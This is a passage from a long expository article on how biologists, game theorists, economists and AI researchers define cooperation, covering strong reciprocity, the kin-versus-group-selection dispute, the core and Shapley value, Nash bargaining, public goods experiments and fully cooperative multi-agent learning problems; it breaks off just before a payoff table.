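The disagreement became sharper when economists and anthropologists applied similar models to humans. In experiments, many people reward those who cooperate and pay to punish those who don't. Fehr and Henrich stress that they do so even in anonymous encounters with unrelated strangers they will not meet again, which neither kinship nor the hope of repayment seems to explain. In *Strong Reciprocity and Human Sociality* (2000), Herbert Gintis called this disposition strong reciprocity, a predisposition to cooperate and to punish non-cooperators even when kinship and reciprocal altruism cannot justify the behaviour. Guala (2010) contrasts this with "weak" reciprocity, and describes reciprocity in general as answering nice actions with nice ones and nasty actions with nasty ones.

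In a 2003 review of human altruism, Fehr and Fischbacher presented strong reciprocity as a powerful incentive to cooperate even when people have no reputation to gain. If enough members of a group are willing to punish those who don't contribute, a selfish member does better by contributing.

That leaves the punishers' own behaviour unexplained. Punishing takes time and invites retaliation, while everyone in the group benefits from the good behaviour that results. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, treat this as a problem of scale, because existing models suggested that altruistic cooperation among non-relatives is stable only in small groups.

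Bowles and Gintis (2003) simulated one possible answer in *The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, basing their model on what anthropologists know of mobile hunter-gatherer bands. Each group has three types of member. Reciprocators always work and ostracise shirkers, Cooperators always work but never punish, and Selfish members work only as much as the threat of ostracism makes worthwhile. A member who works full time produces 0.2 units of fitness, which the group shares equally, but loses 0.1 units of their own. Punishing a shirker reduces the punisher's fitness by 0.1.

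Suppose that a quarter of a group is Selfish and shirks 40% of the time. A tenth of the group's work goes undone, so each member's share of the output is 0.18 rather than 0.2. After subtracting the effort of working, a Cooperator is left with 0.08. A Reciprocator also monitors one randomly chosen member and punishes it if it is shirking. This happens a tenth of the time, so the Reciprocator loses another 0.01 on average and is left with 0.07. The gap between the two almost disappears when shirking is rare, because there is hardly anyone to punish.

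Even so, the gap lets Cooperators slowly replace Reciprocators in a group over time. Selfish members then shirk more because fewer of their neighbours punish, and they eventually outcompete both other types. An isolated group is stable only when everyone is Selfish. With many groups, however, all three types can coexist. Bowles and Gintis started a simulation with twenty groups of twenty Selfish individuals, with the other types appearing only by mutation, and the population eventually settled at roughly equal numbers of each type. They conclude that cooperation can persist among unrelated people and without group extinctions, although in their simulation a group that falls below six members disbands and migrants from the most populous groups take over its site.

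Bowles and Gintis call strong reciprocity altruistic because the Reciprocator bears the cost of punishing shirkers and the group benefits. They state that this cost is a loss of fitness relative to other members of the group, as in Wilson's weak altruism.

### When the group's gain returns to the actor

West and colleagues reply that such models leave out part of the actor's benefit. If a group with more cooperators is more likely to survive, each cooperator in it is more likely to survive too. Comparing members of the same group does not reveal this benefit, because they all share it.

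West and colleagues support the objection with a second model, which is less favorable to the cooperator than the first. N individuals each hold one unit of resource. A lone cooperator puts its unit into a common pot, where it becomes m units for the whole group to share. Groups with more resources do better, so they give the richer group a reproductive success of 1 and the poorer group a success of P. They define an individual's fitness as its share of its group's resources multiplied by the group's success.

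If N = 10, m = 3 and P = 0.2, the cooperator gives up its unit and receives 0.3 back. Each of the nine defectors keeps its unit and also receives 0.3, so it has 1.3. The group has 12 in total, compared with 10 for a group of ten defectors.

| | Share of the group's resources | Group's success | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone cooperator | 0.3 / 12 = 0.025 | 1 | 0.025 |
| Defector in the cooperator's group | 1.3 / 12 = 0.108 | 1 | 0.108 |
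| Member of an all-defector group | 1 / 10 = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The cooperator has less than a quarter of its neighbours' fitness and has lost most of what it started with. Its fitness of 0.025 is still higher than the 0.02 of a member of an all-defector group. While cooperation is rare, nearly all defectors live in all-defector groups, so the cooperator's fitness is above the population average and its type can spread. Because the cooperator gains direct fitness, West and colleagues classify the act as mutual benefit.

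In this example the actor does well because the others benefit, so the example meets their definition of cooperation more clearly than the first one did. If the cooperator's neighbours received nothing from the pot, the group would hold only 9.3 units and would lose to a group of ten defectors.

In general, the cooperator does better than a member of an all-defector group when

m > P(N − 1) / (1 − P),

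which comes to 2.25 in this case. The condition is demanding. With ten members and m = 3, it holds only if P is below 0.25, so a group with 12 units has to do more than four times as well as a group with 10. With a hundred members, P would have to be below about 0.03. The model therefore proves that costly contributions to a group can be in the actor's own reproductive interest, but whether they were in human prehistory depends on how fierce the competition between groups was and how large the groups were. Boyd and colleagues' own model has competition of the required kind. As West and colleagues describe it, groups compete for territory in pairs and the group with more cooperators wins, so a single cooperator could tip the result.

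The actor's direct gain may not be the whole explanation either. In Bowles and Gintis's simulation, children nearly always inherit their parent's type and usually stay in the parent's group, so a Reciprocator's neighbours are more likely than chance to be Reciprocators. Some of the benefit of punishing therefore goes to individuals with the same disposition. West and colleagues would count that as an indirect benefit, even though no individual in the simulation recognises or favours kin. They say that simulations of this type leave the relative importance of direct and indirect benefits unclear, and ask for a more detailed analysis.

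They object to the phrase "altruistic punishment" for the same reason, since it assumes that punishment is altruistic when nobody has yet worked out whether it is. Punishment may be selfish, if it makes the punisher's group more cooperative and so increases the punisher's own number of offspring. It is altruistic if the punisher has fewer offspring as a result but the punished individual then cooperates with the punisher's relatives. It could even be spiteful, if it harms individuals who compete with those relatives.

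West and colleagues also think that "strong reciprocity" names a mechanism (a "proximate" cause) rather than an evolutionary (or "ultimate") explanation, the same distinction that Tinbergen's gulls illustrate. Brain-imaging experiments have found that punishing a non-cooperator activates a region associated with reward, which suggests that people punish because it is satisfying. This proximate finding does not explain why humans evolved to find punishment satisfying. West and colleagues make a similar point about learning and imitation. People may copy successful punishers, but that does not explain why those punishers were successful.

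On their account, people in anonymous one-off experiments are probably acting on a disposition that brought direct benefits in ordinary life but brings none in the laboratory, just as other animals behave imperfectly in artificial tests. Proponents of strong reciprocity see the same experiments as central evidence that self-interest cannot explain human cooperation.

The two sides are closer on fitness than this suggests. Gintis, Henrich and colleagues (2008) argue in *Strong reciprocity and the roots of human morality* that ethical behaviour need not be a means to personal gain, but that it was "fitness-enhancing" over human evolution. A person can punish a cheat without seeking any advantage and have more descendants as a result. So when a biologist calls strong reciprocity self-interested and someone else denies it, the biologist may be referring to its effect on reproduction and the other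 person to the motives behind it.

### Wilson's reply and the rejoinder

In his reply, Wilson accused West and colleagues of mistakes about group selection and called for pluralism, by which he meant that biologists should keep using several equivalent theories because each can reveal something the others obscure. Both sides agreed that the theories were equivalent. West and colleagues had already written that kin selection and the newer form of group selection are mathematically identical and both valid.

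The two-person example illustrates this. If eight individuals, half of them cooperators, are paired in the proportions expected by chance, one pair has two cooperators, two pairs are mixed and one has two defectors. With the original benefit of 3x and x = 0.2, the four cooperators leave 1.4 + 1.4 + 1.1 + 1.1 = 5.0 offspring and the four defectors leave 1.3 + 1.3 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 4.6. Cooperators rise from 50% of the population to 52.1%.

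A group selectionist divides the same change into two steps. The first is selection between groups, which favours cooperation. The pairs leave 2.8, 2.4, 2.4 and 2.0 offspring, so pairs with more cooperators leave more, and if both members of each pair contributed equally, cooperators would rise to 54.2%. The second is selection within groups, which opposes cooperation. Defectors leave more offspring than cooperators in the mixed pairs, which lowers the figure to 52.1%. Cooperators still increase overall because the first effect is larger.

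The two-step account makes clear, as the individual's payoffs do not, that cooperators can increase their share of the population only if groups differ in how many cooperators they contain. If every pair were mixed, cooperating would still raise an individual's own fitness from 1.0 to 1.1, but each cooperator would leave fewer offspring than its partner, and cooperators would fall from 50% to 45.8%. (Kin selection theory gives the same answer, but it has to assign the partners in each pair a negative relatedness.) This is a good argument for describing the process in Wilson's way. But if the two descriptions are equivalent, the success of one can't be evidence against the other. In *Master Class*, a published conversation with the philosopher Jonathan Birch, Wilson says that he has always found the gene-centred view insightful, as long as nobody uses it as an argument against group selection.

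In 2007, David Sloan Wilson and the entomologist Edward O. Wilson argued that the study of social behaviour should be based on multilevel selection, the theory that selection acts on groups as well as on the individuals within them. They treat the rejection of group selection in the 1960s as a turbulent episode in the field's history, and argue that biologists have since revived the idea in a more careful form.

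In their rejoinder, West and colleagues argued that theories which are equivalent in principle can differ greatly in usefulness, and that 45 years of research had shown kin selection to be the more useful one for biologists. They said its models are easier to build and to apply to particular species, including the examples Wilson had chosen to illustrate group selection. They added that kin selection offers a unified account of social behaviour across all living things, while "there is no formal theory of group selection".

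Their 2007 review had given more specific reasons. Kin selection had produced successful predictions about the ratio of males to females in insect colonies, where the corresponding group selection models would be unworkable or so complicated that nobody had built them. Researchers can also measure relatedness with genetic markers, and biologists can immediately interpret a value such as 0.22. The group approach tends to hide whether an actor gains through its own offspring or its relatives', which biologists often want to know.

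West and colleagues also argued that the group approach does harm by leading people back to an older theory. In 1962 Vero Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their own breeding for the good of the group. He argued that groups whose members bred as fast as they could would exhaust their food and die out, while restrained groups would survive. But John Maynard Smith later showed that such selection fails if more than one migrant per group successfully breeds elsewhere, and field studies found that animals bred at the rate that maximised their own lifetime success. Wilson's models contain no such claim about restraint for the good of the group, but West and colleagues argue that readers who learn that "group selection" is valid after all often take this as support for the older theory. They cite examples from research on microbes, parasites and agriculture.

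### Which disagreements were about selection

Some of the dispute was purely verbal. Nobody disagreed about the numbers in the two-person example, and calling the act weakly altruistic or mutually beneficial doesn't change who leaves more offspring. Neither does Trivers's label for reciprocity. West and colleagues concede that biologists can often make and test predictions without settling the classification. For example, they can predict that helpers at the nest will favour their relatives more strongly in species where help makes more difference, without knowing whether the help is altruistic.

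The choice between the two accounting methods is separate from the questions of definition and fact. Since the methods give the same results, counting offspring could not show that one is true and the other false. West and colleagues have a strong case that kin selection has been more productive in practice, which is a reason for researchers to prefer it but does not show that groups play no part in the process.

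The distinction that weak altruism blurs affects what selection can do. When the eight individuals pair at random and cooperation produces only 1.5x, cooperators leave 4.1 offspring and defectors 4.3, so cooperators fall from 50% to 48.8%. The higher output of pairs with more cooperators would alone have raised their share to 51.2%, but their loss within mixed pairs is larger. For this act to spread, cooperators must pair with each other more often than chance. The actor loses x/4 and its partner gains 3x/4, so by Hamilton's rule their relatedness must be above one third. Cooperation that produces 3x spreads even among strangers, while at 1.5x it needs kin or some other way for cooperators to find each other. Using one name for both acts hides this difference. The proposal to define altruism by assortativity separates them here in the same way as Hamilton's table.

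The origin of human punishment is also a question of fact that experiments can bear on. Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012), in *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, tested situations in which two theories make different predictions. One is that punishment evolved to maintain a group's norms, the other that it evolved to increase the punisher's personal gains from cooperation. In each situation, people behaved as the second theory predicts. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, found support for a prediction based on the idea that competition between groups shaped human culture. People were more willing to punish defectors in their own group when it was competing with another, though not more willing to punish cooperators. Neither result settles the matter. People who punish more when their group faces a rival could be protecting the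 group or their own share of what it might win.

### Usage since 2015

Biologists have since moved closer together on the theory than on the vocabulary. In *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* (2017), Wilson claimed that authors who once had to deny that their models involved group selection now almost have to acknowledge that the rival theories are equivalent. He is reporting the success of his own view, but it has support from the other side. Andy Gardner, who had co-written the statement that group selection had no formal theory, published a synthesis, *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, in 2015. In *Master Class*, Wilson quotes Gardner as writing that theorists "now widely agree" that a response to group selection can occur in nature. Birch agrees that this is progress but is troubled by the remaining divisions, and notes that Gardner also claims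 that kin selection can occur without group selection.

The meaning of relatedness has also widened. Birch and Okasha (2015) explain that Hamilton defined it by shared ancestry, and that biologists now use the term for any relevant genetic similarity between actor and recipient, whatever its cause. This makes the theories easier to translate into each other, because cooperators who group together for reasons other than kinship can count as related.

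The meaning of "altruism" has not settled in the same way. *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, a 2018 model of guilt and apology, applies the word to any behaviour in which an agent lowers its own payoff to raise another's, and then explains how reciprocity and punishment can make altruism benefit the individual. Under West and colleagues' definition, altruism that benefits the actor over its lifetime is a contradiction. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection*, published in 2022, still uses "altruistic punishment" for punishers who contribute to a public good and pay to fine defectors, and asks how they can evolve despite their lower payoffs. Two papers can't show how common each usage is, but they do show that the lifetime definition has not displaced the others.

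One obstacle is that many researchers who study human cooperation lack data on their subjects' whole lifetimes. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had groups of ten undergraduates play ten rounds of a public goods game in which they could pay to punish defectors. In one experiment, each group left written advice for the next, so that a habit of punishing could develop over a series of groups. The title calls this behaviour "cooperative altruistic punishing". Punishing has a clear cost within the game, but a few rounds among students cannot show whether punishing raises or lowers anyone's number of surviving children.

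## Cooperation in game theory and economics

Economists and game theorists use "cooperation" in three ways. In game theory, a game is cooperative if the players can make binding agreements. In economics more broadly, people cooperate when they achieve a joint gain, a better result for them than they would get by choosing separately. In laboratory experiments, participants cooperate when they contribute to the group's benefit at a cost to themselves. A single event can fit all three descriptions, as when neighbours sign a contract to pay for a shared well, but many fit only one or two.

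### Binding agreements

The technical meaning of cooperation comes from a problem that arises once a game has three players. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave an example in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Each player names one of the other two. If two players name each other, the third pays each of them half a unit, and otherwise nobody pays anything. A player can win only by having an understanding with another player, which the rules don't provide for. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a seminar held when Nash received the Nobel prize in economics, quotes the book's conclusion that "there seems no escape from the necessity of considering agreements concluded outside the game". Von Neumann and Morgenstern then simply assumed that players would keep such agreements.

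In *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), John Nash developed a theory of games in which each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others. He contrasted these with cooperative games, in which players may communicate and form coalitions that an umpire enforces. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), he explained that he used the word "cooperative" because the two individuals can discuss their situation and agree on a joint plan, and because the theory assumes that this agreement is enforceable.

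Both of Nash's statements combine communication with enforcement. John Harsanyi, who shared the prize with him, later separated the two. In his contribution to the 1994 seminar, a game is cooperative if players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, and so can fully commit to a strategy. He considered a ban on communication in non-cooperative games needlessly restrictive, because talking would not really help players who can't make enforceable agreements. That is true of a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma but not of the Stag Hunt, where a believable announcement can be enough to get both players to hunt the stag. The Stag Hunt is still non-cooperative on Harsanyi's definition, since the hunters' announcements are not enforceable.

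A passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Cooperative vs Non-Cooperative Games* explains that the term "cooperative" refers to the institutions governing an interaction, not to the parties' feelings. One relationship can therefore be partly cooperative and partly non-cooperative. An employer and an employee can sign an enforceable contract about wages and hours, but they usually can't write one about how hard the employee will think. In the technical sense, they play a cooperative game over the wage and a non-cooperative game over the effort, even if the employee resents the wage and enjoys the work.

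### What coalitions can earn

If players can make any agreement they like, the theory needs to describe only what each possible group could achieve, not the players' individual moves. In *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, Ray defines a coalition as any non-empty subset of the players. In the simplest case, where players can transfer payoffs to one another like money, the characteristic function gives each coalition S a single number, v(S), for its overall worth.

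The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of £5, £3, £1 and £0 shows how much difference a contract makes. A player acting alone is worth £1, the amount they can guarantee by defecting, and the pair is worth £6, the most they can earn together. If the two could sign a contract, they would agree to cooperate and would only have to settle how to divide the £6. Without a contract, they both defect and get £1 each.

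Dividing the money is harder with three players. Suppose that three firms can earn nothing separately, and that their coalitions are worth the following:

| Coalition | Worth |
|---|---|
| Any single firm | 0 |
| Firms 1 and 2 | 90 |
| Firms 1 and 3 | 80 |
| Firms 2 and 3 | 70 |
| All three | 120 |

The three firms earn most by working together, but an equal division of 40 each would fail because firms 1 and 2 would receive 80 between them and could earn 90 without firm 3. Game theorists say this pair can block the division. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can block, which means that every coalition receives at least what it could earn by itself.

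In this game the core contains exactly one division. Firms 1 and 2 must together receive at least 90, firms 1 and 3 at least 80, and firms 2 and 3 at least 70. Adding these requirements counts each firm twice, so twice the total must be at least 240. The total is 120, so each pair must receive exactly its worth. Firm 3 gets 120 − 90 = 30, firm 2 gets 120 − 80 = 40, and firm 1 gets 120 − 70 = 50.

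The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, pays each player the average of what it adds to a coalition. To calculate it, imagine that the firms join one at a time and that each receives the increase in worth it brings. There are six possible orders:

| Order of joining | Firm 1 adds | Firm 2 adds | Firm 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 90 | 30 |
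| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| **Average** | **45** | **40** | **35** |

The Shapley value is therefore (45, 40, 35). This division can reasonably be called fair, because each firm's share depends on its contributions and every order of joining counts equally. But firms 1 and 2 receive only 85 between them and could earn 90 without firm 3, so they can block it. Some divisions of the total in this game cannot be blocked by any group, but they all differ from the Shapley value.

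If the three firms together were worth 130, the Shapley value would give firms 1 and 2 about 92 between them and would lie in the core. If they were worth 110, the core would be empty, because any division would leave some pair able to do better on its own, even though no other arrangement earns as much in total. The game in which players name each other also has an empty core. If A and B agree to take half a unit each from C, C can offer A three quarters of a unit to switch sides, and C then gains a quarter of a unit instead of losing a whole one. B could then make A or C a better offer. Being able to make binding agreements doesn't determine which agreement the players will make, or guarantee that a stable one exists.

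Threats can affect how players divide their payoffs as well as what they contribute. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) study a family of solutions, descended from the Shapley value, for games in which players can pay one another. They think it reasonable to expect such players to choose the strategies that maximize the sum of their payoffs, and then to divide that sum according to their power to threaten one another. Players could reach a perfectly cooperative outcome in this sense while one in effect pays another not to do damage.

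### Nash's programme

Nash studied the problem of division in two ways. As an undergraduate, he had written a paper on two-person bargaining that listed conditions a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only one solution meets them all. Kuhn and colleagues present four conditions. Changing the unit or zero point of a player's utility should not affect the result. The players should not pass up a Pareto improvement. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change the result. Players in identical positions should do equally well.

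The only solution that meets these conditions maximises the product of the two players' gains over what they would get if they failed to agree. Suppose that two people who care only about money can share £100 if they agree on a division and get nothing otherwise. An equal split gives a product of 50 × 50 = 2,500, while a 60–40 split gives 2,400, so the solution is an equal split. If the first player would have £20 even without an agreement, the solution moves to 60–40, where each gains £40. Using a product avoids adding utilities that have no common unit, since multiplying one player's utilities by three triples every product and the same division still has the largest.

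The 1953 paper extended the theory to threats. Suppose the first player can commit to a lawsuit that would cost them £10 and the other player £30 if the talks failed. The solution is again 60–40, because each player is then £70 better off than in the lawsuit. The first player gains £10 without carrying out the threat. Harsanyi noted that a threat strengthens a bargainer only if it raises the opponent's cost of conflict by a larger proportion than the bargainer's own. Here, compared with an equal split, the opponent's cost rises from £50 to £80 and the first player's from £50 to £60. Nash stressed that the threat works only if the player making it would be forced to carry it out, since they would not normally want to. In a game that is cooperative in the technical sense, the umpire also enforces threats.

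Nash's other approach was to describe the negotiation itself. In 1951 he proposed treating each step of the talks as a move in a larger non-cooperative game and then looking for that game's equilibria. Game theorists call this the Nash programme. Under it, they argue about whether the model describes the negotiation properly instead of whether a division is reasonable.

In Nash's own model, both players state a demand at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each player gets what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. Any two demands that add up to exactly £100 form a Nash equilibrium, including £90 and £10. To choose among these equilibria, Nash supposed that the players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible. At £90 and £10, asking for another £1 would add 10% to one player's payoff and only about 1% to the other's, but the added risk of getting nothing would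 be the same for both. The player with £10 therefore has more reason to raise their demand, and the player with £90 has more reason to lower theirs. These incentives balance only at £50 each. As the uncertainty shrinks towards zero, the only equilibrium left is the one that Nash had derived from his conditions.

Later theorists obtained the same result from a more familiar kind of bargaining, in which players take turns making offers and each rejection carries a small risk that the talks will collapse. A player should accept any offer worth at least as much as the chance to make the next one. Suppose two players are dividing £100. If the risk is 10%, the first player offers £47.37 and keeps £52.63, because the other player would expect 0.9 × £52.63 = £47.37 from refusing. If the risk is 1%, the first player keeps only £50.25. The players agree immediately, and their shares approach an equal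 split as the risk approaches zero.

*Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program* (Serrano, 2020) reports that theorists have since found non-cooperative procedures that lead to most of the main cooperative solutions, including the core and the Shapley value. The main exception is the stable set, the solution that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves proposed. Details of the procedure affect the result. One model that Serrano describes leads to the Nash solution if players cannot revise their claims and to a different solution if they can revise all of them. In another, each party pledges its own contribution, and then all the parties vote on the whole set of pledges. This procedure can give some parties more weight than others. The model's author used it to compare the 1997 Kyoto climate agreement with the 2015 Paris agreement.

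Eric van Damme, another contributor to the 1994 seminar, points out two limits of the programme. It gives a definite answer only if the negotiation game has a single solution, and a model has to be both realistic and simple enough to solve. Nash thought that each approach helped to justify the other, and van Damme agrees that the axioms are still needed. The bargaining models described here show why two self-interested people would settle on a particular division, but they assume that nobody goes back on it afterwards and do not explain how agreements are enforced.

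### Cooperation through repetition

Players who meet repeatedly can sometimes cooperate without an enforcer, because each can punish the other in later rounds. Suppose that two people play an unlimited number of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both use a trigger strategy, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever.

Whether this works depends on how much the players care about later rounds. The discount factor, δ, is the present value of a payoff of 1 in the next round. A δ of 0.8 might mean that the players are somewhat impatient, or that there is a 20% chance after each round that the game will end. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth

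3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A player who defects gets 5 immediately and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5.

| Discount factor | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 |

The threat to defect is credible without outside enforcement because, once both players are defecting, neither can gain by cooperating alone. So the players can keep cooperating in a game that is non-cooperative in the technical sense.

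A known final round undermines this argument. Both players would defect in the last round because doing so could not affect later play. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Flood and Dresher's two volunteers knew they would play a hundred rounds, and the experimenters took their frequent cooperation as evidence against Nash's equilibrium. Nash replied that the rounds were not separate games. He conceded that constant defection was the only equilibrium of the hundred-round game but argued that trigger strategies come very close to being one. With the payoffs used here, two players who always cooperate would get 300 each, and the most either could gain by deviating is 2, by defecting in the last round. Nash also doubted that people could reason backwards through a hundred rounds, so he thought the game without an end might describe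 their situation better.

The folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, generalises the result about trigger strategies. It states that if players are patient enough and can see what the others have done, any possible combination of average payoffs can be an equilibrium outcome of the repeated game, as long as each player gets more than the minimum payoff the others could hold them to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this minimum is 1, because defecting always earns at least 1.

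This makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium however patient the players are, and some very unequal arrangements can be equilibria too. Suppose both players cooperate in one round, Row defects while Column cooperates in the next, and they keep alternating. Row averages (3 + 5) / 2 = 4 and Column averages (3 + 0) / 2 = 1.5. Column is exploited in every second round but still does better than the 1 it would get from permanent defection, and the threat of permanent defection can sustain the arrangement if δ is at least about 0.85. The theorem doesn't determine whether a particular pair will share the gains equally, share them unequally or fail to achieve any, so predicting what people will do requires further evidence about their expectations or history.

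### Cooperation as a joint gain

When economists talk about cooperation between firms or governments, they usually mean that the parties do better together than if each chose separately, rather than a type of game or strategy. According to Harold Kuhn, who chaired the 1994 seminar, Albert Tucker invented the Prisoner's Dilemma story for a talk to psychologists, as an example of an equilibrium that is not socially desirable. With the payoffs used here, each player gains 2 when both cooperate. In the four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2, each player gains 20 tokens when all four cooperate.

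This definition doesn't depend on how the parties reach the better result. They might sign a contract, rely on trigger strategies or be taxed. If a government forced all four players to pay their 20 tokens into the pot, each would end up with 40, the same as if they had all volunteered, but many people would hesitate to say that the players had cooperated.

In *A Cooperative Species* (2011), Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis avoid this difficulty by defining cooperation as something people do, namely "engaging with others in a mutually beneficial activity". Their examples include employees working together, neighbours maintaining local amenities, and ordinary exchange between buyers and sellers. By this definition, someone who values their bicycle at £60 and sells it for £80 to a buyer who values it at £100 is cooperating, because each ends up £20 better off.

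The bicycle's seller makes no sacrifice. Bowles and Gintis call this kind of cooperation mutualism, because it brings a net benefit to the person who cooperates as well as to others. (West and colleagues use "mutualism" only for cooperation between species.) Bowles and Gintis call cooperation altruism if the person would have had higher fitness or other material payoffs by not cooperating. Their definition of cooperation therefore allows a cost to the individual but does not require one.

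### Cooperation as a costly contribution

Experimenters usually choose payoffs that make contributing a sacrifice, because they can't infer a participant's willingness to help others from a contribution that a purely selfish participant would also make. They report the amount contributed as the level of cooperation. Nash worked on some of the earliest experiments on games with several players. Van Damme reports that Nash and three co-authors found in 1954 that repeating a game could make play more cooperative and that the number of players affected how competitive play was.

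In the best-known experiment on contributions and punishment, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put participants in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens per round (*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, 1999; journal version 2000). Every token contributed to the group project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. A contributor therefore lost 0.6 tokens on each token, while the group as a whole gained 0.6. If nobody contributed, each member kept 20 tokens, and if everyone contributed everything, each ended up with 32.

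Participants played ten rounds of this game without punishment and ten with it, and some groups played the rounds with punishment first. In those rounds, members learned what the others had contributed and could then assign them punishment points. Each point removed 10% of the recipient's income from the round. The person who assigned it also paid, starting at one token for the first point, with further points costing more. In the "partner" sessions, the same four people stayed together for all ten rounds. In the "stranger" sessions, the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, so punishers were much less likely to benefit if a free-rider later contributed more.

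If every participant cares only about their own money and expects the others to do the same, the option to punish should make no difference. Nobody would pay to punish in the final round, so nobody would fear punishment then, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In the experiment, average contributions rose a great deal:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | about 19% of tokens | about 58% |
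| Partners | about 38% of tokens | about 85% |

Contributions usually fell over the rounds without punishment, but with punishment the partners' contributions rose to around 90% by the final round. People who contributed less than the rest of their group received more punishment the further they fell short.

A small amount of punishment can change a selfish person's decision. If three members contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the free-rider ends up with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 tokens and each contributor with 24. If each contributor then assigns the free-rider one point, the contributors drop to 23 and the free-rider loses 30% of 44, which leaves 30.8. The fourth member would have had 32 by contributing everything. Punishment points also have an advantage over the trigger strategy, which in a group of four can punish a free-rider only by withdrawing contributions from everyone.

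These results show that many people will pay to punish free-riders and that the threat of punishment increases contributions. They don't by themselves show that the groups became better off. With punishment, the strangers contributed 58% of their tokens, or about 11.6 each, which would give an average income of about 27 tokens before any losses from punishment. Without punishment, they contributed 19%, which would give an average income of about 22.3. Punishment therefore raised joint welfare only if the average participant lost less than about 4.7 tokens per round through punishing others and being punished. A researcher who measured cooperation only by contributions would record a large increase whether or not welfare rose.

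### Cases in which the meanings separate

The table below applies the three meanings to six cases. A "joint gain" here means that all participants do better than they would have by choosing separately.

| Case | Binding agreement possible? | Joint gain for the participants? | Costly contribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms sign a joint-venture contract and both profit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two firms negotiate such a contract, but the talks fail | Yes | No | No |
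| Two sellers sign an enforceable agreement to keep prices high | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two players sustain cooperation through trigger strategies | No | Yes | Only within a round |
| One person contributes to a public good and three free-ride | No | No | Yes |
| Four people contribute to a project that returns half of what they put in | No | No | Yes |

The price agreement is a cartel, and it meets the technical definition just as the joint venture does. If the two sellers each earn £10,000 a month when they compete and £15,000 when they keep prices high, both also gain from the agreement. In a characteristic function that lists only the sellers as players, the pair is worth £30,000 and their customers' losses don't appear. Some theorists use a partition function instead, in which a coalition's worth also depends on how the remaining players have grouped themselves. This accounts for effects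 between coalitions, but still only among those included as players.

In a repeated game, whether cooperation is costly depends on how many rounds are counted. A player using a trigger strategy gives up 2 in every round by choosing 3 over 5, so the contribution looks costly in any single round. Over the whole game, the same player gains if δ is above 0.5. Biologists avoid this problem by counting effects over a lifetime. Experimenters usually can't, so they define the cost by the payoffs of the game they have set up.

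In the usual public goods game with a multiplier of 2, a lone contributor raises the group's total but ends up worse off. An economist who defines cooperation as mutual benefit would say cooperation had failed, while an experimenter would give the contributor the highest possible score for cooperation.

The contribution in the last row is wasteful. Suppose the multiplier is 0.5 instead of 2. Someone who contributes 20 tokens gets 2.5 back and gives 2.5 to each of the other three, so the contributor loses 17.5 and the others gain 7.5 in total. If all four contribute everything, the group is fully cooperative as measured by contributions, and every payment is a sacrifice that benefits others. But each member ends up with 10 tokens, when they would have kept their original 20 if nobody had contributed.

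## Cooperation in multi-agent learning and tests of language models

Economists who run a public goods game set the payoffs, but researchers who train artificial agents can also choose what the players care about, because the agents learn to collect whatever reward the researchers program. The simplest choice is to give every agent the same reward, and AI researchers have long called such problems "fully cooperative". Other researchers give each agent its own reward and use "cooperative" only for certain kinds of behaviour. Now that language models can play a game from a written description, researchers also report how often a model picks the cooperative move, or how long a group of models preserves a shared resource.

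### Problems with a shared reward

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. The standard model of a fully cooperative problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, and each agent observes only part of it. Each agent then chooses an action using its policy, a rule for acting on what it has observed. The state and the agents' combined actions, a, determine the probability of each possible next state and a single reward, R(s, a), which every agent receives. The problem is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total reward.

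Hanabi fits this model because its players share a score. Players can see everyone's cards except their own and may give only a limited number of hints. Researchers also use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and both receive the same reward for each soup they deliver.

In this usage, "cooperative" describes the task. Two untrained agents that block each other's way for a whole game of Overcooked are still working on a fully cooperative problem. Liviu Panait and Sean Luke's 2005 survey of cooperative multi-agent learning describes the subject more loosely, as agents that try to solve tasks jointly or maximise utility through their interaction, but it doesn't require them to succeed either. A game theorist would call Overcooked a common-interest game, and a non-cooperative one if the cooks cannot make binding agreements. The cooks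 would not need an enforcer, because neither could gain by abandoning the best joint plan.

A designer can turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a fully cooperative problem by paying each player the sum of both players' payoffs. With the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the table becomes:

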